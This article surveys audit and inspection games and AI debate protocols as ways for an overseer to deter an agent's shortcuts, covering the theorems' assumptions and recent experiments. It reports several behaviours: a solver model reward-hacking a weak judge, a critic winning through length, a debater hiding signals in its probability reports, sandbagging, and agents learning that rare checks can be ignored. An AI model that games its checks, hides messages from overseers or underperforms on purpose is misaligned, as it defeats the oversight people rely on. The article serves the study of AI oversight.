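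In the single-task example, a higher penalty lets the overseer check less often, since a penalty of $c$ requires checks with probability $1/(1+c)$. If each check costs 1 and each unit of penalty costs 0.04, the total cost is $1/(1+c)+0.04c$, which is lowest at $c=4$. At 0.05 per unit of penalty, the best penalty is $\sqrt{20}-1$, which is irrational. Exact solutions of Blocki and colleagues' model can also be irrational, so in general a computer can only approximate them.

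Blocki and colleagues explain why trying many punishment levels is too slow, even though the problem is a linear program for any fixed level $x$. If the inputs have *K* binary digits, the amount $a$ that each unit of punishment subtracts from the auditor's payoff can be as large as $2^K$. Even a tiny error in $x$ can then greatly reduce that payoff, so the auditor would have to try exponentially many levels. A binary search can also fail, because the auditor's payoff may have several peaks as the punishment rises.

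Their approximation scheme first solves two special cases by linear programming: no punishment, and certain inspection of the intended target. In every other optimal solution, each remaining target is either never inspected or exactly as attractive to the employee as the intended one. Sorting the targets by what an unaudited violation gains the employee leaves at most *n* ways to divide them into these two groups. In each case the equalities determine $p_t$ from $x$, and the computer finds the best $x$ from the roots of a polynomial. For each intended target, the running time is of order

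$$n^5K+n^4\log(1/\varepsilon).$$

Each extra digit of accuracy adds only a fixed amount of computation, which is a stronger guarantee than an FPTAS requires. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several inspectors, each able to audit only some targets, and allows a separate punishment for each target.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, consider many agents, such as applicants who may overstate their entitlement to a benefit. The auditor commits to an inspection rate for each type of claim, and the applicants settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the auditor. An algorithm can get as close as desired to the highest payoff the auditor can approach, in time quadratic in the number of types, but an exact optimum may not exist. The single-task example suggests why. If an indifferent agent takes the shortcut, the overseer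 must check more than 20% of the time, and it can always lower its rate slightly while staying above 20%.

### Checking rules in use

Security agencies have used similar rules. Besides the Los Angeles airport patrols, Letchford lists a system that the US Federal Air Marshal Service has used since 2009 to assign marshals to international flights, and one that began scheduling Coast Guard patrols in Boston in 2011. Two more, for fare inspections on the Los Angeles transit system and for airport security nationwide, were still being evaluated in 2013. These systems show that large organisations can compute random schedules and follow them, but their use alone is not evidence that attackers respond as the model predicts.

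A real patrol may cover several targets at once, and there may then be no schedule that achieves the best coverage probabilities for the individual targets. Letchford identifies two classes of problems in which such a schedule always exists and gives algorithms for finding it.

Inspection games, which researchers have applied to arms control and tax auditing, give an inspector a limited number of inspections to spread over time. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) gives explicit formulas for the equilibrium probabilities in one such game. If the inspector can commit to these probabilities, the other party obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain, and the inspector's payoff rises.

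As in matrix games, computation becomes harder when the overseer doesn't know which type of agent it faces. *Open problem* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a game in which a defender protects some of a list of targets against an attacker whose payoffs depend on a hidden type. Finding the defender's best commitment is NP-hard. It is still unknown whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find an equilibrium without commitment. Conitzer first wrote up this question for a 2015 research programme and posted it in October 2026. Conitzer and colleagues have an algorithm that seems fast, but they cannot prove that it always runs in polynomial time. If it does, finding an equilibrium is easier than finding the best commitment in this game, whereas the opposite is usually true in matrix games.

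### A debate with a leader and a follower

All these rules assume that a check reveals whether the agent misbehaved. But an overseer checking a long program or a research paper may be unable to tell. In AI debate, a proposal for such cases, two AI systems argue about an answer until they reach a point simple enough for a person to judge.

One obstacle is the obfuscated arguments problem. For example, a dishonest debater can claim that a large composite number has no factors in any of ten ranges. Both debaters can quickly verify that the number is composite, but neither may be able to find a factor, so the opponent cannot say which of the ten claims is false.

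Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, address this with a protocol that they first published in 2025. The overseer fixes the rules and rewards, and two agents then play a zero-sum game:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives a probability for "yes", and the prover earns a small reward in proportion to the probability given to its answer.
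2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the answers to the subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, the prover gains if it named the direction of the change correctly and loses if it named the opposite one.
4. The prover picks a subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2. At the last level, a human judgement takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

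In the example with ten ranges, the estimator can assign probability 1 to exactly one claim being false and give each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1, and the prover gains little.

The prover is the leader and the estimator the follower. An honest prover can commit first because its strategy works against every estimator, however powerful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not give the estimator a universal strategy of this kind. They construct its probabilities by repeatedly finding and correcting errors that the prover's strategy could detect, so that strategy must be fixed first.

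Let ρ measure how sensitive the arguments are to errors in the subclaims, and let *d* be the number of levels. An honest prover earns about $1/\rho^{d+1}$. Take this amount as the unit of payoff, and suppose that each player is within ε units of optimal play. Then:

- Honesty would earn the prover at least $1-2\varepsilon$, after allowing for questions on which the assumptions fail.
- A prover that answers a share $\gamma$ of questions wrongly can earn at most $1-\gamma+\varepsilon$ against a suitable estimator, and another ε if the estimator is only nearly optimal.
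- The prover's own strategy earns at most ε less than honesty would, so $1-3\varepsilon\le 1-\gamma+2\varepsilon$, and $\gamma$ is at most $5\varepsilon$.

The theorem therefore guarantees correct answers to more than a $1-5\varepsilon$ fraction of questions. This is an average over the training questions, so it doesn't guarantee a correct answer to any particular one.

### What the guarantee rests on

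The stability assumption limits the effect of small errors. If the answer to each subclaim changes with probability at most ε, the answer to the main claim can change with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. Suppose a claim is true if most of nine studies support it, and six do. Overturning it requires two of those six to be wrong, which gives ρ = 3. If all nine subclaims must be true, as in a proof with nine steps, one error overturns the claim and ρ = 9. The definition of stability in the 2025 version of the paper left an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

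An honest prover that knows only unstable arguments loses even when it is right. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats this as a limit on usefulness rather than safety, because the protocol then gives no answer instead of a false one. A second assumption is that the prover can correctly answer every subclaim it raises.

The numerical requirements are strict. With ρ = 3, five levels and ε = 0.01, the unit of payoff is 1/729. Both players must be within about 0.000014 of optimal play, and each of the two assumptions may fail on at most one question in 72,900. These conditions guarantee that 95% of answers are correct.

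The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover. For *q* subclaims per level, the proof gives a bound proportional to $2^{3q}$, which is polynomial in the length of the question only if *q* stays fixed. With nine subclaims and the figures above, the bound is around 10^20 times the length of the question, ignoring constant factors. A much smaller estimator may work equally well, but the proof doesn't show how to find one, because each step of its construction uses the true answers.

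### Later protocols and experiments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that works for the same class of problems without a leader. The first debater answers all the subclaims, and the second either shows that the argument is too sensitive or picks a subclaim at random. In the example with nine studies, the second debater picks one of the six that supposedly support the claim. If the claim is false, at least two of those six answers are wrong, so the second debater picks a wrong one with probability at least 1/3. Over five levels, one debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/243, and 1,000 independent debates all miss it with probability at most 1.6%.

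Honesty is now each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. By the formula for a single task, even one debate deters a false answer if the penalty for being caught is at least 242 times the gain from an unnoticed false answer. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that can only query human judgements needs on the order of $\rho^d$ queries, so a better design would have to use more knowledge of how people judge to avoid this growth.

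Training experiments have so far used simpler debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy held up through much more training. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

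The experiment also showed how an agent can respond to a flawed check. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long criticisms. Kenton and colleagues trained a single model in both roles at once, giving each role about half of every batch. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update, so that the prover always learns against a near-best response. The experiment therefore supports debate training in general but does not test the leader-follower order.

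*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that debate helps a weak judge only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The theorems assume that the final human judgement is correct, but people make mistakes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar scientific topics before and after they read a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but hearing from a single AI adviser did not help. Results for AI judges were mixed. The judges assessed whole claims, which is harder than answering the small final questions in a recursive debate, but their error rate is still too high to ignore.

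### Does a trained agent behave like a follower?

An overseer who sets a checking rate has to know what the agent gains from a shortcut. The overseer designs the training reward, which supports the assumption that they know this. Kenton and colleagues found that the training reward could override a conflicting goal, since training still raised a model's accuracy when they prompted it to pursue a misaligned aim. However, a goal given in a prompt may be easier to override than one acquired in earlier training.

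Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show why a fair win doesn't reveal everything a debater wants. In the debate they analyse, one side reports a probability for each step of a computation, and the judge tolerates small errors. The debater can shift its reports slightly to convey information about an unrelated matter and still win. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for errors that persist over many rounds, which leaves less room for such signals but requires more work from the judge.

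In the single-task example, suppose the agent privately gains 2 from the shortcut instead of 1. If the overseer checks 20% of the time, the agent then expects 0.8 from taking the shortcut, and the overseer would have to check a third of the time to deter it. With one task, an overseer can check often enough to deter an agent with the largest plausible gain. With many tasks and a limited budget, uncertainty about the agent's payoffs leads to hard problems like Conitzer's.

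The theory also requires the agent to respond optimally. Reinforcement learning moves the agent toward optimal responses, and the solver that exploited its judge shows that this training can find profitable responses quickly. But an agent that learns from experience may not react to rare checks. In theory, checking one task in 1,000 with a penalty of 999 deters as well as checking one in five with a penalty of 4. Yet an agent that takes the shortcut 1,000 times in training has a 37% chance of never meeting the rarer check, in which case it learns that shortcuts always go unpenalized.

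A capable agent might also hold back deliberately. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists this as an open problem for debate, where a player may withhold its best answer so that training cannot reinforce that answer. The robust commitments described earlier allow for a follower that falls slightly short of a best response, but the overseer must know how far short it may fall.

Finally, the announcement has to be credible. Blocki and colleagues argue that an audit rule, like a cryptographic algorithm, should work even when everyone knows it, so the overseer can publish the rule and let others verify that the checks happen. An agent in training doesn't have to believe the announcement, because the checks affect its rewards directly.

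The people who pay for the checks may still have reasons to abandon them. In the single-task example, a committed overseer spends 0.2 per task on checks that find nothing, and would save that money by stopping. Kim (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, therefore applies security games to the people and institutions around an AI system as well as to the model. One application is allocating scarce reviewers before a release. If the overseer stops checking while the agent is still learning, the agent will eventually discover that shortcuts are worthwhile again.
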